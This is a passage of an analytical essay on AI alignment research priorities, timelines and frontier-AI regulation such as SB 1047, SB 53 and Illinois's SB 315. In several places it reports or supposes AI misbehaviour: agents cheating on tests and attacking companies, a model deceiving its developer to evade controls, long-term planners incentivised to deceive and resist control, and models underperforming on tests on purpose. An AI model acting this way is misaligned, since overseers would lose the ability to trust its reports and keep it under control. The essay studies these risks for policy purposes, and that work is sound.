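A single value of M can also be an average of very different possibilities. You could get 30% for a successor by giving Byrnes a one in three chance of being right, with an M of 90% if he is, and assuming that the successor is perfectly safe otherwise. The most likely outcome is then no risk. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the spread around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate. A catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong, so worlds with very low risk are more common than a single figure suggests.

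The spread can also raise the risk, if the same thing makes a successor both dangerous and early. A learning method that needs only a few chips might do this. Suppose a successor has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if Byrnes is right and a 15% chance if he isn't. The average is still 30%, but the risk by 2035 is one third of 0.6 × 0.9, or 18%, which is twice the result of multiplying the two averages.

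The last mistake is to count preparation that nobody does. A late date lowers M only if people use the time to prepare. If there is a 30% chance that they do enough to halve M for every successor, and otherwise nothing changes, M averages 25.5% and the risk by 2100 is 23%, not 13.5%. The off-ramp claim can cause this problem, because someone who hears that dangerous AI is far away may decide that the work can wait.

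Pessimism can have the same effect. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Both groups might put the risk at 90%. If everyone takes the second group's estimate to mean that the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, they may stop trying to prevent one that was avoidable.

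## Choose research priorities under uncertainty about the successor

People who accept the off-ramp claim have a reason to move some alignment research from language models to their successors. How much they should move depends on *q*, the chance that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe is a successor. *q* can be well below their confidence in the off-ramp claim, since a language model might be able to cause a catastrophe without being AGI.

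Byrnes's argument for hedging doesn't require a high *q*. In *My AGI safety research*, his December 2025 review of his own work, he argues that different researchers should prepare for different kinds of algorithm, because AGI doesn't exist yet and nobody knows for sure which kind it will use. He considers brain-like AGI by far the more neglected possibility.

### Who works on what

The available headcounts support him on neglect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many full-time equivalents work on each research agenda:

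| Agenda | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Improving language models' behaviour through training and prompting | More than 500 "in some sense" |
| Guaranteed-safe AI, which has to prove that its plans are safe | 10 to 100 |
| Scientist AI, which predicts without acting | 1 to 10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 to 5 |

The bottom three rows add up to between 12 and 115 people. Even this range overstates how many people work on successors, because some research on guaranteed safety is about language-model agents. Funding is also uneven. Arb Research lists most of the AI industry as funders of the work in the top row, but lists only the Astera Institute as a funder of brain-like AGI safety.

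These numbers are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole technical field has about 600 people, up from 300 in 2022. If more than 500 of them worked on one group of agendas, fewer than about 100 would be left for all the others, so the two counts probably use different rules. Even so, no plausible correction would make the two kinds of work equally crowded.

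### A worked allocation

Suppose that work on language models is worth 1 if a language model is the first dangerous system, and that 30% of its value carries over if a successor is. Work on successors is worth nothing in the first case. In the second it is worth 0.5, because researchers have to do it before the system exists. The expected values are then:

LLM work = (1 − q) + 0.3q

successor work = 0.5q

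| q | LLM work | Successor work | How many times as neglected successor work must be to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| 35% | 0.76 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

There are 500 people working on language models and 12 to 115 on successors. If both kinds of work were equally crowded, you would need to be more than 83% sure that a successor comes first before choosing to work on successors. But if each doubling of the people on a problem adds the same amount of progress, one more person contributes in inverse proportion to the number already there. Successor work is about 4 to 42 times as neglected, which is above the threshold of 2.6 at q = 50%, so the next researcher should work on successors.

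Greenblatt's estimate that language models have a 65% chance of being the main route to AGI, if it comes before 2035, suggests a *q* of about 35%. The threshold is then 4.3, at the bottom of the range, so successor work would still be at least about as good. (He also expects more than 30% of present work to carry over, which would raise the threshold somewhat.)

The same assumption about doubling gives a target for the whole field. At q = 50%, the best split is in proportion to the two scores, so about 430 of 600 researchers would work on language models and 170 on successors. Trying to reach 170 straight away would be a mistake, because five people can't supervise a hundred newcomers, and the doubling rule probably exaggerates how much the first few people in a field achieve.

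Some of the other assumptions matter a lot:

- If early work on successors is only 5% as effective, not 50%, the threshold at q = 50% rises from 2.6 to 26.
- If a fifth of successor work also helps with language models, the threshold falls to 1.9.
- If a successor would be three times as dangerous and researchers could remove the same share of the danger in either case, the threshold falls to 1.3.

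The first of these is the most worrying, since a field can be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Moving a few dozen people still looks like a good bet at any *q* above about a third. They would also find out how effective early work is, the number we know least about.

### Reward design as a field

Some of those people could work on reward functions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, posted in December 2025, Byrnes asks researchers to work out which reward function, if any, would produce an AGI that cares about people's welfare for its own sake.

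Byrnes illustrates how much depends on this small piece of code with AlphaZero, which gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If the two numbers were swapped, a program that would have become superhuman at winning Reversi would instead become superhuman at losing it. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from reward and mostly ignore the circuits that determine what is rewarding.

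Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that researchers often overlook reward design because they assume a good reward is readily available. An earlier survey, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to the reward functions in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Experts made these mistakes even though most people agree on what good driving is, so a reward for good conduct in general will be much harder to write.

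The field could build on existing work. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, for example, includes the question of how similar two reward functions must be before a system can safely maximise one in place of the other. Byrnes told a reader that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, also belongs in the field, along with curiosity and other additions to the basic reward.

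Byrnes's own work gives some idea of how hard the problem is. He has two general plans, and *My AGI safety research* says that both have "severe issues".

One approach is to shape the AGI's desires directly, for instance so that it wants to obey the law or invent a better solar cell. He worries that these desires won't survive as the system keeps learning and its concepts change. He also dislikes that the result would be so alien, since no agent with that kind of motivation has ever existed.

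The other is to base the reward function on human social instincts, an idea he also explores in *Reward Function Design*, a companion to his December proposal. Besides his doubts about giving an AI a human upbringing, he fears that these instincts work well only among people of roughly equal power, and that this rough equality has to last for as long as the system runs. An AGI that could outthink everyone wouldn't meet that condition.

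Byrnes spent 2024 mainly on the neuroscience and 2025 on applying it to alignment, which he found much slower going. He points out that questions about the brain have answers and plenty of existing experiments to draw on, while the alignment problem may have no solution. For 2026 he planned to look for a solution or prove that none exists, including by writing pseudocode for reward functions and training environments and working out which parts researchers could test in advance.

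One commenter doubted that any reward function could be enough. The commenter expects extreme results whenever a very capable system maximizes a single number, however well that number is designed. The environment, the training data and tools for inspecting the system would then matter as much as the reward. This is a good reason not to assign every researcher to reward design, but such research would still be useful if it showed that no safe reward function exists, because developers would then know not to rely on one.

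Another commenter said that language models need the same research on reward design. In the commenter's view, people mostly study the few kinds of reward that companies already use and seldom try others to see how the model's behaviour changes. If so, this research would be useful whichever system comes first, and researchers could start experimenting now.

### Work on systems that keep learning

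A third option is to study language models that have gained some of the abilities current ones lack. *My research agenda and work* proposes predicting how developers might add continual learning and executive function (the ability to manage one's own thinking and actions), and what new alignment problems these additions would cause. The author considers such extended models the most likely route to an AI capable of taking over, but accepts that something like Byrnes's brain-like AGI could overtake them.

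*From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes planners with world models as a development of the current paradigm, because large research communities already work on such topics with the biggest models. Safety researchers could therefore study some of what LeCun wants from a successor to language models without waiting for a complete one.

The case for this work as a hedge is weaker than you might expect. Suppose it is worth 0.7 if a language model comes first and 0.4 if a successor does. If all three options are equally crowded, it beats the other two only when *q* is between 75% and 87.5%. Work on present models is better below that range, and work aimed purely at successors is better above it. A better argument for this work is that developers are already adding these abilities, so its results could be useful soon.

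### Watching for new methods

*From AGI to ASI* says that true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict but shouldn't be ignored for that reason. It recommends research that doesn't depend on the paradigm, such as work on the theoretical limits of superintelligence. A cheaper precaution is to pay a few people to follow unfashionable areas of AI and run standard tests on anything promising.

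Suppose five people watch for the successor for ten years, using 50 researcher-years. If they spot it a year before anyone else would have, 500 language-model researchers can switch to it a year sooner. All of their work that year then applies to the successor, instead of 30%, so the gain is 500 × 0.7, or 350 researcher-years. The project is therefore worthwhile if it has at least a one in seven chance of success. But if they spot the successor only a month earlier, the gain is about 29 researcher-years, which is less than the project uses even if success is certain. Anyone who shares Byrnes's expectation of a takeoff lasting weeks should therefore put less effort into watching and more into preparing in advance.

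### Short timelines or long ones

The value of all these options depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* separates how likely a date is from how much difference your work would make if that date turned out to be right, two things people often confuse.

The usual argument is that work makes more difference if AI arrives soon. Fewer people will have had time to help, so each person's work matters more, and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. A world that resembles today's is also easier to plan for.

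Forethought replies that if the critical period comes later, people have time to build up resources and understand the problem better first. Another version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, grants that urgent work also builds a research community, which could move to other problems if AI turns out to be further off. But people would still lose something by putting off all the slower work until then.

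In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that nobody has enough evidence to settle on a date for AI's arrival, so people should plan for a wide range of dates. He considers how the community should divide its work as well as what each person should do. Building a field, training researchers and doing basic research are more useful if AI arrives late.

An example shows how this compounding works. A researcher can either start research now or first spend three years training two people who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, after which all three do research. In this example, dangerous AI has a 25% chance of arriving in three years and a 75% chance of arriving in ten.

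| Choice | Researcher-years if AI takes three years | Researcher-years if it takes ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start research now | 3 | 10 | 8.25 |
| Train two people first | 0 | 21 | 15.75 |

Training is the better choice unless a year of research in the short case is more than 11 times as valuable as a year in the long one. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than "short timelines are neglected". However, two recruits for three years' work is a good result, and some people who plan to train others will train nobody.

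*q* also depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives by 2029, its developers will probably have built it from language models, because they would have had little time to develop anything else. A successor is much more plausible by 2045. Someone might reasonably put *q* at 10% if AGI arrives in the next few years and 70% if it arrives later. Researchers who focus on short timelines therefore have more reason to work on language models, even if they doubt that these models will lead to AGI. The main exception is Byrnes's kind of successor, which could appear early because it would need few chips.

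Unfinished research may still be useful if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could ask a capable AI to continue it, and that the AI would need less judgement if people had already clarified the problem. This depends on the AI being trustworthy enough, so it helps most if language models remain fairly well aligned. In that case, a clear statement of the reward problem, with a list of failed solutions, might be among the most useful things to give them.

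Institutions also have to prepare without knowing what will succeed language models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investing in evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research, and warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if AGI arrives on the earliest credible dates. A testing institute that can examine only chatbots would need rebuilding if a different kind of AI replaced them. Also employing people who understand reinforcement learning and robotics would cost a little more now but help the institute adapt faster.

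### Whether to hope for AGI built from language models

If language models are easier to align than their successors, helping them reach AGI first might seem sensible. Christiano came close to this view in July 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He called language-model agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems", partly because people can read their intermediate steps, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued. At each step, the model acts on its estimate of what a person would approve of. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker, and therefore safer, underlying models.

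He also worried about an overhang. Companies were spending billions on bigger models and perhaps only millions on agents, so a later rush of investment could produce sudden progress. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, through better agents, would slow it down by half a day later, and that a day of preparation near the critical period was worth about two today. On those figures, the half day gained later would offset the day lost now. If the later slowdown were 0.9 days, the top of the range he found reasonable, the gain would be worth 1.8 days today, against the one day lost.

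Christiano tentatively thought better agents would be good for safety, but he strongly discouraged people from trying to speed up agent development for the sake of safety. He expected companies to make the improvements anyway.

One part of Christiano's case has held up poorly. He wrote that agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared, but by 2026 they were cheating on tests and attacking real companies. A commenter on his post had expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning instead of relying on steps people could follow, and developers have since moved a long way in that direction. Christiano's argument still supports readable agents with mild training, but many of today's agents aren't like that.

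Byrnes says no to the idea of favouring language models, for three reasons:

- He doesn't think they can reach AGI.
- If they did, they would probably invent the more dangerous kind of AI themselves.
- Getting them that far would probably remove what makes them safe now.

If Byrnes is right that language models can't reach AGI, favouring them is futile, though it needn't be harmful. The prediction that they would invent a successor is a better objection, though they might also help people prepare for that successor. The third reason, which Byrnes considers the most important, is the strongest objection to the plan to favour language models because it removes the safety advantage the plan relies on.

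People who care about safety should therefore favour particular ways of building AI, whatever the resulting systems are called. In language models, readable reasoning, mild rewards and weights that stay fixed between tests are all worth preserving. If a company drops these features to reach AGI sooner, the main reason to prefer its approach no longer applies.

### Whether to publish work on successors

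Research on how to align a successor could help people build one. Christiano argued for openness about what existing language models can do, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. His reasons don't apply well to new designs. He thought that published tests mainly inform outsiders, since people who build language models already know roughly what the models can do. But publishing an idea that a successor still needs would be most useful to the people trying to build it.

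He also thought single ideas seldom matter much in a crowded field. He noted that people independently discovered chain-of-thought reasoning several times within two months of GPT-3's release, so keeping it secret would have gained very little. In a field with few researchers, it might take years for someone else to have the same idea. If Byrnes is right that the successor needs little computing power, a small team could also act on a single published insight.

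The overhang argument supports publishing anyway if progress would then be gradual, because early work on successors would use up the easy improvements before companies invested heavily. But if the first impressive system is at most two years from superintelligence, there would be little time to benefit from slower progress.

Total secrecy would do harm too. Byrnes hopes that developers of a brain-like AGI will have a literature to consult when they write its reward function, and they can't consult unpublished work. A reasonable compromise is to publish reward functions, the ways they fail and tests for catching those failures, but to be much more careful with anything that improves the learning algorithm. The line isn't always clear. A reward for curiosity, for example, can make a system more capable as well as change its goals. Researchers should ask for a private review of such work before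 they post it.

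## Judge the claim when it is used against regulation

The argument that language models can't reach AGI has some force against particular AI rules but much less against regulation in general. Opponents of rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have used versions of it since at least 2024 to argue that laws written with AGI in mind are premature.

### How opponents have used the argument

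California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm from their models if they failed to take appropriate safety measures. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, it would have applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. They cited risks such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. LeCun, then at Meta, replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, partly because of their "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be".

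LeCun also had objections that would matter just as much if language models were a direct route to AGI. In July he had posted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (Fortune, 2024). *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, from The Decoder, reports his warning about regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. The venture capital firms a16z and Y Combinator opposed the bill too, and Fortune (2024) reports that critics found its language too vague.

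Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a more careful case in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", and that the bill based liability on tests and guidance that didn't exist yet. She saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

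Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. The AI researcher Andrew Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and quoted Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

The argument returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people were disappointed. Within days David Sacks, an investor and the White House's special adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). He wrote that doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind (his post is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)). Instead, he said, five American companies kept overtaking one another, and their models still needed people to set objectives and check the results. He also called predictions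 of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would accept the story that AI progress was slowing and feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a post on LessWrong, claimed that Washington was already deciding that AGI was "no longer a worry". These are commentators' impressions, which are weaker evidence of influence than a vote or an abandoned bill.

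Sacks's evidence shows that no company had a runaway lead in August 2025, and he acknowledged that this could change. The evidence is especially weak for someone who accepts the off-ramp claim, because close competition between language models is a poor guide to how suddenly a different kind of AI might arrive.

Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Sacks appealed to international competition, equating calls for more safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race for AI dominance. This seems somewhat inconsistent with his earlier post. A country might still want to lead in a technology that is merely useful, but it loses less by coming second if AI is going to be less powerful.

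### The case for waiting

The opponents' best argument is that regulation could reduce access to open models, which is a concern even if AI is useful and can do harm. Small companies and academics rely on models that large companies release openly. If the large companies become liable for what strangers do with those models, they may stop releasing them. Lofgren noted that Meta had already decided to withhold some advanced models from Europe because of European rules. The loss of access would be immediate, but the rules may provide little safety if the danger comes from a machine nobody has invented.

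Legislators might also regulate the wrong thing. A law based on the AI safety research of 2016 would probably have dealt with reinforcement learners in games. Companies would have spent years complying with a law that might have barely applied to chatbots. If language models could reach AGI, legislators could at least examine the right kind of system before writing rules for it, so the off-ramp claim strengthens this point.

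This is a good argument against laws that prescribe how to build or test an AI. It is much less convincing against a duty to report serious incidents, because legislators can use a report that a system attacked someone without knowing how the system works. Lofgren herself supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for public research computing. California kept versions of both in SB 53, which it passed a year later, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Her objections were largely to one bill, and her point about missing evidence is weaker after the incidents of 2026, although none of them caused mass casualties.

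### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose an approach to AI policy for sceptics. They argue that nobody can put a reliable probability on AI catastrophe. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but AI risk has no comparable record or model. They also think a government loses legitimacy if it restricts people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. So they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

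Their answer is resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means using licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to limit who can get powerful AI. Their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites fuzzers and similar tools, which have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders used them to make software safer. Governments could guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

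Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions such as the free press
- building knowledge and capacity, for example through transparency requirements and more technical experts in government
- direct precautions such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protections
- spreading AI and power over it more widely, for example through open models and several competing regulators

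They say the first three will help however AI develops. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously and staying ready to change course.

So even two prominent critics of AI alarm favour the main kinds of duty in SB 53. In the 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they also list auditing among the measures both camps accept. They complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action on any of these measures.

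They oppose only "extraordinary" interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The criterion about responsibility suits misuse better than misalignment. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is mainly to blame, but if a developer's own agents attack a company without being told to, the developer is the obvious party to restrict.

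If Byrnes is right about the successors to language models, one of their arguments becomes stronger. They warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat nonproliferation, and Byrnes expects a successor that needs only a few chips. Society would then depend heavily on resilience, and would have to build it in advance, because being ready to change course would not be enough if takeoff lasted only months or if somebody had already released the weights.

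*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post that is sympathetic to some of the essay's policies, replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes. Someone could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say and still support a good deal of regulation.

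### Sceptics who want regulation

Marcus doubts that language models will reach AGI and has long wanted governments to regulate them. In May 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI should have a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and that an agency should monitor it afterwards. He was worried about convincing falsehoods and unreliable advice, and later about a reckless owner. None of these dangers requires AGI. If anything, someone who thinks a product is unreliable has more reason to want safety checks on it.

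High expectations for AI don't settle whether to support a particular regulation either. Anthropic's chief executive expects very powerful AI soon, yet the company initially opposed SB 1047. After several amendments, it said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The details of the bill mattered more to the company's position than any forecast about AGI.

### A test for any proposed rule

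Three questions help to separate the off-ramp claim from the other arguments about a rule.

1. What harm is the rule meant to prevent?
2. Does that harm require AGI? If it doesn't, the limits of language models are no reason to reject the rule.
3. If legislators wait, will they still be able to act later?

The third question depends partly on how long lawmaking takes. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the engrossed text, an official version from before the signing, the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin in January 2028. If the signed law keeps that date, those duties will begin about 18 months after the signing, on top of the time it took to pass the bill. Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive results from a successor and superintelligence. A legislature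 that waited for those results could have no rules in force for most or all of that period. It would have a better chance of acting in time if progress were more gradual, as in Greenblatt's view.

Waiting to regulate also has value, because bad laws can be hard to remove. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software, and it took both court rulings and executive action to lift the restrictions. A rule that imposes little burden and is easy to repeal therefore needs less justification than a ban.

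| Rule | Harm | Does the harm require AGI? | What waiting could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Attacks or deception by an AI that its developer keeps quiet about | No | Evidence about early failures |
| Liability for catastrophic harm, as in SB 1047 | Help with weapons, attacks on infrastructure | No | Deterrence until a later law passes |
| Limits on open-weight releases | Misuse by anyone who downloads the model | No | Control over weights that nobody can recall |
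| A ban on very capable long-term planners | An AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Probably something close to it | The chance to act at all, if takeoff is fast |

The off-ramp claim bears directly only on the rule in the last row, and it helps opponents of that rule only if the successor is far off. The other rules could still be bad ideas, but opponents have to argue that separately. Limits on open-weight releases, for instance, would do some of the damage to open research that LeCun fears.

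### Whether current laws would apply to a successor

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. California's law is already in force. New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

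All three apply to a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a foundation model as a model that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, and that is adaptable to a wide range of tasks. California's definition, which the legal site CounselStack reproduces, is the same.

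Neither definition mentions text or language. A large world model trained on video could qualify, so LeCun's design wouldn't be exempt from these laws just because it isn't a language model. The status of a pure reinforcement learner is less clear. Its developer could argue that a system that learns from its own experience has no "data set", and a court would have to decide.

Computing power is a bigger gap. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations (DLA Piper (2025)). The table applies both figures to estimates from the debate about takeoff.

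| System | Operations in training | State threshold of 10^26 | EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10^22 | 5,000 times too small | 500 times too small |
| One estimate of a human brain's lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | About 330 times too small | About 33 times too small |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 times too small | Above |
| An early successor that needs 1,000 human lifetimes | 3 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

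If Byrnes is right, the state laws wouldn't apply to the most dangerous system anyone had ever built. If Greenblatt is right, they would apply to the first, inefficient version, but perhaps not for long. A threefold gain in efficiency would bring an equally capable model below the laws' 10^26 threshold. That would take about four months at MIRI's central estimate of a twentyfold gain each year, or about four years at Byrnes's 30% a year.

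The state laws count computation from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer. It is unclear whether this includes the computation a system uses to learn on its own while people use it. Even if it does, a system that used as much computation as a human brain would need more than 300 lifetimes of experience to reach the threshold, though many copies that shared what they learned could reach it sooner.

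The EU's threshold is less rigid because it only creates a presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so a successor that needs less compute could still face the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. It would first have to count as a general-purpose model. The Act defines these models by their generality, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines give an indicative test of whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A robot's planner might meet neither condition, though the guidelines allow for exceptions.

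The state laws also require only companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. This largely answers the complaint that safety rules crush start-ups, but it also exempts a start-up that builds a successor to language models, even one as well funded as LeCun's AMI Labs, because investment isn't revenue. In New York, a company that only builds on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could exempt a firm that connects its own small planner to a rented language model.

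The harms these laws cover would fit a successor to language models much better than the thresholds do. The Illinois text covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps to make weapons, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state, which matters because Byrnes expects superintelligence before any public release. But the text defines catastrophic risk as risk from a *frontier model*. If Google built a dangerous successor with little computation, it would still be a frontier developer because of its language models, but the duty to report incidents wouldn't extend to the successor.

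The incident rules are narrow even for today's models. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Under the Illinois definition, a similar attack would probably count only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

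### How legislators could close the gap

California's legislators recognized part of the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require new legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025)). The state's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

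The department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition of a "covered model" through yearly regulations (California Legislature's *SB 1047*). An early draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, but legislators removed this power. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can generally update rules faster than legislatures can. People who say that nobody can write rules for technology that doesn't exist yet should want an agency to have this power, though it would also give officials more room to extend the rules without a vote. CalMatters' record, checked on 30 November 2026, showed no version of SB 53 later than September 2025, although a separate bill could still amend the law.

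The criteria for California's review make it hard to replace the compute threshold. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on these criteria, but a capability threshold does badly because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it. Legislators could keep the compute threshold and add a second trigger for any system that matches a covered model on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers of systems covered only by the second trigger would learn late that the law applied to them, but that is better than leaving those systems uncovered.

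In *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025), Osogami also argues that the scale of computation is a poor guide to the risk from AI agents, and proposes regulating them by how far they act autonomously. This rule would cover a successor trained on a few chips. But it would also cover a harmless program that runs unattended for months, so it would need to take account of what the system can do.

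### Regulating long-term planners directly

The most direct proposal for successors concerns the way they choose actions. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents, including reinforcement learners, have an incentive to deceive people and resist control. They add that tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive in sufficiently capable agents. They conclude that governments should forbid developers from building these agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

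This category would include Byrnes's brain-like AGI and LeCun's planner, whatever data they learned from. It might also include a language model trained with enough reinforcement learning on long tasks, which seems right if planning is the source of the danger.

Enforcement would be much harder. Regulators would need to decide when an agent is "sufficiently capable", and a model could hide its abilities by doing badly on tests on purpose. Controls on resources could work against a system that needs a giant cluster but would do little against one that needs ten chips, so the ban would be least effective against the kind of successor Byrnes fears most.

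If LeCun is right that human-level AI is distant, such a ban would stop few products today. It would still discourage research like his, and legislators would be imposing it because of a theoretical argument. The reporting requirement is easier to defend now. Developers would have to tell a regulator when they trained a capable long-term planner, however little computation they used, but could continue their work. Regulators couldn't find everyone who ignored the requirement, but they would learn about most serious projects at well-known companies, and could ask for a ban later if the reports justified one.
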